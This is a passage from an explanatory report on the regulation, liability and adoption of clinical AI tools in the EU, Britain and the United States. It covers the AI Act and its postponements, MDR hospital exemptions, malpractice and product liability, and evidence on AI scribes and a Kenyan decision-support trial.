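| Risk management | List foreseeable harms, such as a pharmacist stopping a drug that a patient needs, then reduce them and keep checking |
| Data governance | Show that the training records suit the intended patients, and look for gaps and bias |
| Documentation | Describe the design, training and tests in enough detail for a notified body to judge them |
| Logging | Record events automatically, so that staff can trace a wrong alert |
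| Information for users | Tell the hospital what the model is for, how accurate it is and where it does badly |
| Human oversight | Let the pharmacist understand and override an alert, and guard against automation bias |
| Accuracy and robustness | State the accuracy, cope with faults such as a missing laboratory feed, and resist tampering |

The hospital must also use the model as the instructions describe, put a trained person in charge of oversight, monitor the model, and keep its logs for at least six months.

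The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum AUC or other pass mark, so a lot depends on the technical standards that define what is appropriate. If a maker follows an official EU standard, regulators presume that it has met the duty that the standard covers. Uncertainty estimates might help makers meet the Act's duties on information and oversight.

Most of these standards are still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last revised in October 2026. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only standard published so far, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

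### What is law and what is only proposed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Missing standards were one reason for the regulation. It is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

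The Act also lists some uses that are high-risk regardless of the product, including the triage of emergency patients. The date for these uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Software on sale before the relevant date is generally exempt until its maker changes the design significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the model, even though models need regular updates.

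The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the Omnibus as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) agrees that little of substance changed, but criticizes this. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

Besides giving machinery makers more time, the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. AI in Section A products has to meet the high-risk duties directly, while for Section B the EU writes any such duties into the product's own law. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must now add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, so the protection should not disappear. Medical devices got only what Mondaq's *EU AI Act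 Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* calls a "partial compromise".

They may still get the full version through a revision of the device regulations, which the European Commission put forward in December 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the revision would move medical devices to Section B as well. According to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would also relax the classification of certain devices, end fixed five-year recertification and make notified bodies' timelines predictable. The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11.

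The European Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. It kept most of the Commission's text but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its own position on 8 December. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
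|---|---|
| MDR, including the present Rule 11 | Law, and applies now |
| AI Act duties for emergency triage | Law, but apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI medical devices | Law, but apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices move to Section B | Proposed |
| Relaxed classification and no fixed recertification | Proposed |

If the reform takes effect before August 2028 and still includes the move to Section B, the high-risk duties will never apply directly to most medical AI. Developers planning products now have to guess whether to prepare for those duties.

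The changes to classification could matter just as much. If a new Rule 11 put a model in class I, its maker would no longer need a notified body. The model would then normally stop being high-risk under the AI Act too, even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

### Time, money and who wants lighter rules

Certification is slow. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the MDR and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission, and a certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. These figures cover every kind of device and come from a period when thousands of older products needed new certificates at once, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI developer would face now. Even a year is a long time when the patients and treatments a model was built for are changing.

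The total cost is harder to estimate, because notified bodies must publish their standard fees but the maker also has to pay for collecting evidence and running a quality management system. A study for the Commission, done before the AI Act became law, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, or €550,000 to €687,000 over five years. The study was about AI in general, and a medical device company already has such a system, so its extra cost would be much smaller. The Commission estimated the other costs of the Act at roughly €9,000 to €14,500 for a system worth €170,000.

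A university team with one model and no quality system is in the worst position. Its costs are about the same whether one hospital uses the model or a hundred do. This is a good argument for the permanent university units that Perry and colleagues propose, because one quality system can serve many models.

Makers mostly want simpler rules. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, broadly supports the proposed changes to the diagnostics regulation and wants some of them to go further. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts on a panel in Barcelona also called for a simpler framework for AI in health products.

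The EU's AI Act overlaps with its Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which already requires risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. To limit duplication, the Act lets a maker keep a single set of documents and go through a single assessment. Some of the Act's duties go well beyond the MDR, especially those on training data, logging and human oversight. A developer who had to show that the training data suited the intended patients might have caught some of the failures that hospitals later found.

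The main opposition comes from the certifiers. After the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. It had similar objections to the Council's position. Its members sell these checks and so have a financial interest in keeping them, but the warning could still be right.

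TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* suggests lighter checks and lower costs for makers with a proven record of quality and safety. This would reward good behaviour, but a new company or a university has no record to show and would still pay full price.

The breast cancer clinicians in the survey described earlier valued regulatory approval, but they valued free access more. Clinicians have reasons to want both. They can't audit a neural network between appointments, so they have to rely on someone else to do it, but they lose a free tool if certification makes it impossible to maintain.

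The case for strict rules is that patients seldom know which software analysed their scans and can't choose another. Moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act need not harm patients if the device regulations take over the Act's duties, as the machinery rules must. If they don't, the reform will remove protections before anyone can see whether they work.

### Models that a hospital makes for itself

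European law already has something like the separate regime that Gottlieb wants for American hospitals. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make a device for its own patients without a notified body or a CE mark. It still has to meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, and several conditions apply:

- The hospital can't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
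- It needs an appropriate quality management system.
- It must justify in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs well enough.
- It has to document the design and performance, and publish a declaration that identifies the device.
- It must review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.

Since such a device doesn't need a notified body, it normally isn't high-risk under the AI Act's product route either.

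The exemption suits models that work best where they were built. For example, each of the three Dutch hospitals with its own intensive care model could in principle have used that model under the exemption.

The exemption's conditions become a problem when a model works well and other hospitals want it. If a hospital across town asks for a copy of the kidney model, the first hospital can't hand it over, because the exemption doesn't allow transfer to another legal entity. One of them would have to find a manufacturer and pay for certification, or the second hospital would have to build and document its own version. Researchers rightly want external validation, but the exemption keeps the models that would benefit most from it in one institution.

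The condition about equivalent devices can also force a hospital to stop using a model that already works. If a company launches a certified kidney alert, a hospital that wants to keep its own must show that the company's product doesn't meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. The lower price of its own model isn't a valid reason. To make the comparison, the hospital may need to test the company's product on its own records, which is useful but requires staff and the vendor's cooperation.

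The exemption covers only institutions whose main purpose is to care for patients or promote public health, so a university computer science department that builds a model needs a hospital to take it over and accept responsibility for it.

The Commission's proposal would loosen the exemption, for instance by letting hospitals share a device where patient safety or public health justifies it. This seems sensible, provided someone checks the model again at each new hospital. An exemption with no limit on sharing would let a widely used model avoid outside review, as Epic's first sepsis model did in the United States.

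The AI Act exempts AI developed only for scientific research, and it largely exempts the testing of a product before launch. But developers have asked where research ends, and the European Commission plans to issue guidance on how the research exemption applies to the development of medical devices.

### Britain

Britain left the EU before the MDR applied, and it has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device rules date from 2002 and follow the older EU directives, so a lot of decision software is still in class I. The kidney team could quite possibly certify its own model and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for use in Leeds, but still need a notified body to sell it in Lyon. It would need one for Belfast too, because Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

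The MHRA has said for years that it intends to put more software in the higher risk classes, but so far the larger change has been to monitoring. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to collect more safety data on devices in use in Great Britain and report serious incidents faster. For a model that drifts, this may be more useful than a stricter check before launch, provided that hospitals can supply the data, though the English chest imaging programme suggests that many can't.

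British hospitals also have more freedom with their own models. If a hospital makes a device and uses it only on its own patients, the device does not legally count as having gone on the market, so most of the device rules don't apply until the hospital supplies it to another organisation.

The MHRA tests new approaches in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox it launched in 2024. Companies and regulators use the sandbox to work through a product's problems together before settling how the rules should apply. The pilot group included a model that predicts which people with chronic lung disease will get worse, a generative tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, and software that monitors other models after installation. A second group followed in 2025.

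Taking part in the Airlock doesn't mean a product is approved. The programme's main value is that it lets the MHRA investigate questions before writing rules about them, such as what evidence would show that a tool rarely invents findings. The programme is far too small to help most developers directly, so they will benefit only if official guidance reflects its lessons.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare and asked it to recommend a new framework in 2026. Its deputy chair is England's Patient Safety Commissioner, who represents patients.

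Britain's most important decision may be whether to keep accepting European certificates. Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices under arrangements that end in 2028 or 2030, depending on the device, and the MHRA has proposed accepting them indefinitely. This would spare makers a second certification for a smaller market. But if the EU moves a model into class I, it could then be used on British patients without any outside body having examined it, regardless of how the MHRA classified it.

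## Who is liable when a clinical AI tool is wrong?

A European certificate or an American clearance lets a company sell a model, but doesn't determine who must compensate a patient if the model is wrong. That depends mostly on general negligence and product liability law, much of which is older than clinical AI.

Suppose the kidney model estimates an 8% risk for a patient taking a painkiller that can harm the kidneys. No alert appears, nobody checks her medicines, and she loses much of her kidney function. In the United States, she could sue the clinicians who treated her, the hospital, or the company that made the model.

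### What the patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim against the pharmacist, she must show that he owed her a duty of care, that his work fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and that this caused her injury. Her lawyers might argue that a competent pharmacist would have noticed the painkiller without an alert. Models tend to work better for some groups of patients than others. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, point out that this makes it hard to prove a clinician should have known that an output was unreliable for a particular patient.

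Patients must also prove causation, which generally means showing that better care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a pharmacist's check prevents only 40% of such injuries, a patient could lose even if the pharmacist was careless, although some states compensate patients for the lost chance of avoiding harm.

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and sometimes for that of independent doctors whom patients reasonably believe to be its staff. It may also be liable for its own negligence if it bought the model without checking it or failed to monitor it. Courts have rarely considered this second kind of claim for AI. They would judge the hospital partly by what other hospitals do, so a failure to monitor is harder to prove negligent if few hospitals monitor their models.

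In a product liability claim against the company, the patient usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she does have to show that the product had a defect. The kidney model misses 20 of every 100 injuries even when it works as intended, so one missed injury is weak evidence of a defect. In most states she must also show that a reasonable and safer design was available. If the model is a regression formula, her expert might be able to point to a badly chosen weight. If it is a neural network, the expert might have to retrain it on better data and show that the new version would have flagged her, and would probably need the company's records to do so.

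American courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product at all, partly because a clinician makes the final decision.

### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside medicine. Few of the decisions involved medical AI. In one of the 51, Lowe v. Cerner, the court upheld a claim that a badly designed screen in drug-management software had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

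Sampson v. HeartWise (2023) is closer to the kidney example. A heart screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the licence gave physicians the final decision and the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law.

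Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers. In a case outside medicine, one court dismissed a design claim partly because it did not consider algorithms to be products. A developer's liability can therefore depend on which state the patient lives in and on a contract that the patient has never seen.

Mello and Guha found that patients struggled most when they could show that software had produced an error but not how or why. They also found that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a confusing screen could be applied to a neural network.

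Published decisions cover only a small share of malpractice cases. Most cases settle out of court and out of the public record, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) still cite the shortage of real negligence cases involving medical AI as a reason to run experiments.

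### Following or rejecting the advice

With few court cases to draw on, legal scholars have tried to work out how ordinary malpractice law would apply. Price, Gerke and Cohen published the best-known attempt in 2019. In their example, a doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and an AI system recommends either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor can follow the advice or give the other dose, and the advice may be right or wrong.

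| | AI recommends the usual dose | AI recommends the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows good advice | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |
| Doctor follows bad advice | Injury, but probably not liable | Injury, and probably liable |
| Doctor rejects good advice | Injury, and probably liable | Injury, but probably not liable |
| Doctor rejects bad advice | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |

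The doctor gave the high dose in both cases where she is probably liable. The usual dose is the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do, so giving it protects her from liability whatever the AI recommended.

This could discourage doctors from using AI where it would help most. Suppose that, among patients for whom the AI recommends the high dose, 30 in 100 do badly on the usual dose and only 10 in 100 do badly on the high one. If a doctor ignores the AI, 20 more patients in every 100 do badly, but she is probably not liable to any of the 30. If she follows it, she could be liable to any of the 10. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that AI is legally safest as a "confirmatory tool". A hospital has less reason to pay for a system that doctors use only when it agrees with them.

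An AI system's recommendation may become the standard of care if professional guidelines endorse the system and most specialists follow it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could then be negligent for not using it. This shift will probably take time, because courts often protect doctors who follow an older practice that a respectable minority of the profession still accepts.

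The table also fits treatment better than diagnosis. A radiologist who misses a tumour can't defend herself the way a doctor can by showing that he gave the usual dose. The legal test is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, and if the AI marked the right spot on the image, the patient's lawyer can use that as evidence.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the ovarian cancer case on American adults who could serve as jurors. Each participant read one of four versions, all ending with the treatment harming the patient, and then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and added 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors.

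| Average rating | Usual dose, as AI advised | Usual dose, against AI advice | High dose, as AI advised | High dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, jurors gave a lower rating to a doctor who rejected the AI's advice and gave the usual dose than to one who gave five times as much because the AI recommended it. If jurors cared only about the standard of care, they would have rated the usual dose highly whether or not the AI recommended it. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may encourage doctors to use AI rather than deter them.

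About a third of the people who completed that study failed comprehension checks, so the researchers excluded them, but the results were similar when they kept everyone in.

Tacconelli and colleagues say their results replicate the earlier ones. The American ratings follow the same order, but the differences are much smaller. The penalty for rejecting advice to give the usual dose fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. They also describe accepting and rejecting the high-dose advice as equivalent, but their test rules out only differences above about 0.8 points, so it can't rule out one as large as the 0.71-point penalty they treat as a real effect.

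The German doctors' ratings are useful because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. These doctors were more lenient overall and rated the two doses almost equally when the AI had recommended them. But they came from academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts who testify in court.

The same problem is worse for radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. Different groups read that the radiologist had no AI, that the AI had also missed the condition, or that the AI had found it.

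In the brain bleed case, 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, 50% when the AI had also missed it, and 56% when there was no AI. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. In the cancer case, 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 79% when the AI had found the cancer and about 65% when it had missed it.

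Some participants also learned how often the AI's "nothing found" results were wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the problem, this information lowered the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34% in the brain bleed case, and lowered it to 56% in the cancer case. An accurate error rate could therefore help the defense in court, but a hospital can present one for its own patients only if it has tested the model on them.

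Radiologists may also be more likely to be found liable if they read a scan only after seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors, described by Penn State, the radiologist always missed a bleed that the AI had found. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. But reading every scan twice would use up much of the time that AI saved in the Swedish breast screening trial.

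All the participants judged short written cases without hearing opposing experts or talking with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. Price and colleagues worry that malpractice law encourages doctors to ignore unusual advice, but the experiments suggest that jurors may also push doctors to agree with the AI even when they have good reason not to. Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, expects this pressure to cause unnecessary scans and follow-up visits. It could also reinforce automation bias.

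### How contracts move the blame

The patient decides whom to sue, but contracts affect who pays. A licence may state that the clinician makes every final decision, as HeartWise's did. It may also contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Medical Economics (2025) notes that these terms can shift liability long before a case reaches court. It also reports on focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons generally accepted that they remain responsible even when they use AI.

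Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate liability terms with AI developers. They suggest that a fair contract might make the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for misuse or poor installation. They think hospitals can insist on such terms because many AI companies are competing for their business.

That is probably true for a large hospital choosing between start-ups. It is less likely to be true for a small hospital using a model from its record-system supplier, which it can't easily replace. The division can also be hard to apply. If a sepsis model misses a case because the hospital set the alert threshold too high, a court would have to decide whether that was an output error or poor installation.

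An indemnity is also worthless if the company goes bankrupt, as one English trust's chest software supplier did.

Some developers accept liability for their tools' errors. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system IDx-DR, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries the system causes. This makes sense because IDx-DR gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Accepting liability also shows buyers that the company trusts the system's accuracy.

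### When FDA approval blocks a claim

Federal law can block some state-law claims before a jury hears them, which lawyers call pre-emption. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements.

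In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review assesses whether a device is equivalent to an older one, not whether it is safe. Most AI devices have come through this route, so their makers get little protection from such claims. The Court has not decided whether the makers of devices authorised through the De Novo route, such as IDx-DR, are protected. This law does not protect the makers of software that falls outside the definition of a medical device.

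### Who should answer for generative devices?

In October 2026, groups representing American healthcare providers responded to the FDA's August discussion paper by asking the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya). The American Hospital Association had already asked for standards requiring vendors and developers to evaluate AI devices after installation, with the amount of checking depending on the risk (AHA, 2025).

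The FDA can require makers to test and monitor their products, but state courts and legislatures mostly decide who compensates an injured patient. Stricter FDA review could even make it harder to sue developers if it put more products through premarket approval, which can pre-empt state-law claims.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA that badly designed rules could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. It wants the agency's risk assessments to consider whether a human reviews a device's output before it affects care, and how qualified that person is. This is a reasonable way to assess risk, but a company could make the same point in court to blame the reviewer, and the mock jurors were already inclined to blame a radiologist who disagreed with the AI.

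The providers' case is strongest for faults in the training data or design, which a hospital usually can't inspect. It is weaker for faults that only the hospital can see, such as a missing laboratory feed or staff who ignore the alerts.

Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, but shifting liability to developers who withhold the information needed to adapt and monitor a model. This would give developers a good reason to share test results, and patients wouldn't have to work out which employee or company was at fault. Small hospitals would be in a difficult position, because they might receive all the information and still have nobody able to use it.

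### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU has made it easier to sue the maker. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a scanner or in the cloud. Free, open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially.

The maker is liable for defects even if it was careful. It can't use a contract to avoid a patient's claim, so a licence like HeartWise's would not protect it. It is also liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

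The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but courts can help her in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
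- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries it can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

If the kidney patient showed that the model missed far more injuries at her hospital than the maker had reported, she might not have to explain which part of the neural network was at fault. But the second presumption depends on what the safety rules require. If the EU exempts medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk duties and doesn't replace those duties, patients will have fewer breaches to cite.

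The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped patients get evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who sues a doctor or hospital for negligence therefore still depends on national law.

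Under the directive, a hospital can also be liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back into service. This could discourage hospitals from retraining models on their own patients' data, even though retraining is sometimes what makes a model accurate enough to use.

### Has liability stopped hospitals from using AI?

Clinicians and lawyers have expressed concern about liability. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, quotes one who asked "who will take the blame????" and another who thought AI would be more welcome with less litigation risk. JD Supra quotes Mello and Guha's warning that concern about liability can lead healthcare organisations to make "overly conservative decisions". None of these sources describes a hospital that dropped a tool because of a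 lawsuit.

Hospitals have installed a lot of AI despite worries about liability. Clinicians' concerns about accountability did not stop the English chest imaging programme, for example. Beger (2026), who works for the imaging company GE HealthCare, argues in *The Hard Part of AI Is Not the Algorithm* that AI raises the standard to which jurors hold clinicians, but also cites a survey of 43 large American health systems in which 90% had deployed imaging AI.

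These figures cover only tools that hospitals installed. Liability may have kept other tools from reaching a contract, or led companies to sell tools that assist clinicians instead of ones that work more independently. One way to find out would be to compare adoption in American states with stronger and weaker limits on malpractice damages.

Liability is probably a bigger obstacle for models built at universities than for commercial ones. A company expects legal risk and can insure against it, while a research team may struggle to find anyone willing to be the legal manufacturer. But it is hard to tell how much of that reluctance comes from fear of being sued and how much from the other burdens of the role.

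The threat of lawsuits has not reliably led organisations to drop weak models either. Many kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model long after the Michigan study. A jury might well consider that negligent, but a patient whose sepsis the model missed may never learn that it had scored her.

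## Why have generative AI tools spread faster than prediction models?

Hospitals have adopted generative AI despite worries about liability. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of American hospitals used generative AI integrated with their record systems in 2024. Everson and colleagues expected about half to be using it by the end of 2025. Richwine and colleagues put the 2025 figure at 61%, or 77% including tools that are not integrated, compared with 69% for predictive AI. Use of integrated tools nearly doubled in about a year, whereas predictive tools have had decades to reach their present level.

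The most common generative tool is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In the 2025 survey, 73% of hospitals had one. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) used Epic's customer data instead of a survey and found that 62.6% of hospitals with Epic's record system had adopted a scribe or were installing one by June 2025.

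The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked doctors instead of hospitals, in January and February:

| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Visit notes, charts or billing codes | 21% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

In the survey, 72% of doctors used AI for at least one task. The headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offered. Some health systems are well ahead of the average. At Stanford Health Care, 48% of clinicians use AI scribes, while executives had expected 30% by now (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way*).

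Many doctors use OpenEvidence, a search tool built for clinicians, to answer medical questions. Handler calls it a dominant player and notes that doctors often use such tools without going through their hospital's IT department.

Data on patients' use are older and more limited. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults asked a chatbot about health at least monthly. The share is probably higher now. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of doctors thought most of their patients were using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them about it.

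### Five differences

The kidney model differs from these tools in several ways that could affect how fast they spread.

| | Kidney model | Ambient scribe | Question-answering tool or chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device status | Possibly a device, depending on whether staff can check its reasoning | Usually not a device if it only writes notes | Depends on its intended use, and often unclear |
| Setup work | Live data feeds, an alert threshold and someone to respond | A microphone and an app, sometimes with copying and pasting | An account |
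| Who gains | Patients, while the pharmacist gets more work | The doctor, on the same day | Whoever asks the question |
| How visible errors are | One wrong risk looks just like a right one | The doctor heard the conversation and can correct the draft | A doctor can check the answer, but a patient often can't |
| Who pays | The hospital, with no fee to recover the cost | The hospital, which may gain from better billing | Often nobody at the time of use |

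AI scribes are easier to sell because they generally aren't regulated as medical devices, but this can't be the main reason they have spread faster, because many risk scores that probably need no FDA clearance haven't been adopted either.

A lack of evidence doesn't explain the difference either. Most hospitals had bought an AI scribe by the time the hospital survey closed in October 2025. A month later, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reported that no randomised trial had yet examined the effects of scribes.

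Finances partly explain which hospitals use AI scribes. After adjusting for other differences, Yang and Graetz found scribes at 68% of the most profitable quarter of hospitals and 58% of the least profitable quarter. But only 29% of for-profit hospitals had them, compared with 70% of non-profit hospitals. If scribes clearly paid for themselves, we would expect for-profit hospitals to be among the most likely to buy them.

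Ease of setup better explains why hospitals install these tools so quickly. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used products from companies other than their record-system supplier, and many of these tools can run without a connection to the record. Small rural hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to have predictive AI, but were not clearly less likely to have generative AI. The survey can't establish that these two gaps differ. Epic's sepsis model also fits this explanation, because it spread quickly among hospitals that already had the software it ran on.

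The British stethoscope trial showed, though, that easy installation doesn't make doctors use a tool. Scribes have probably spread faster mainly because they take over a task that doctors dislike, while alerts add to doctors' work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review published in 2026, describes trials in which scribes reduced doctors' workload and a study in which sepsis alerts increased it.

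Doctors may use generative AI more for some tasks than others because its errors are easier to spot in those tasks. The same chatbot can summarise a guideline or suggest a diagnosis with no extra setup, but summarising guidelines is more than twice as common. Richwine and colleagues also think hospitals adopted AI scribes quickly because they saw them as low-risk, although their survey didn't ask about this.

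### How much time do scribes save?

Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to usual practice. Over two months, Nabla cut the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% (plausible range 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Doctors with either scribe reported somewhat less burnout, but they knew which group they were in. They also said that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors.

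*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial of an AI scribe at the University of Wisconsin, which the scribe's vendor did not fund. The 66 clinicians started using the scribe in three waves of 22. They spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation and felt less exhausted, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, but their professional fulfilment did not clearly improve.

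A larger, non-randomised study compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at five academic centres. Users spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours, HIT Consultant reports. One of the researchers said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that savings this small probably don't fully explain the changes in burnout. Perhaps doctors find it less tiring to correct a draft than to write one, or can pay more attention to the patient.

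Reiter is unimpressed by the time saved in the Nabla trial, because his student measured a 9% saving in 2022 with a far weaker language model. Years of progress seem to have added almost nothing, and he thinks this is because doctors still have to check every note. He also points out that a doctor who spends 10% of the day on notes saves only 1% of their day. His argument is a fair warning against expecting better models to save much more time. But doctors in the trial used Nabla in only about 30% of visits, so if notes for the other visits took as long as before, the saving where they did use it could have been close to a third.

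Doctors also tend to overestimate how much time AI scribes save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most users said they saved hours of work outside clinic each week. But the record system's logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week.

### An AI second opinion in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and alerts the officer if something looks wrong.

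Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered nearly 40,000 visits. Clinical officers with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Achieving this required actively encouraging the officers to use the tool.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the group without it.

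After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. The trial therefore doesn't establish a benefit, though a modest one remains possible, at best about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

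Expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. But they could judge only what an officer wrote down, so a tool that prompts fuller notes may raise ratings more than it improves care. Antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever, for example, hardly changed.

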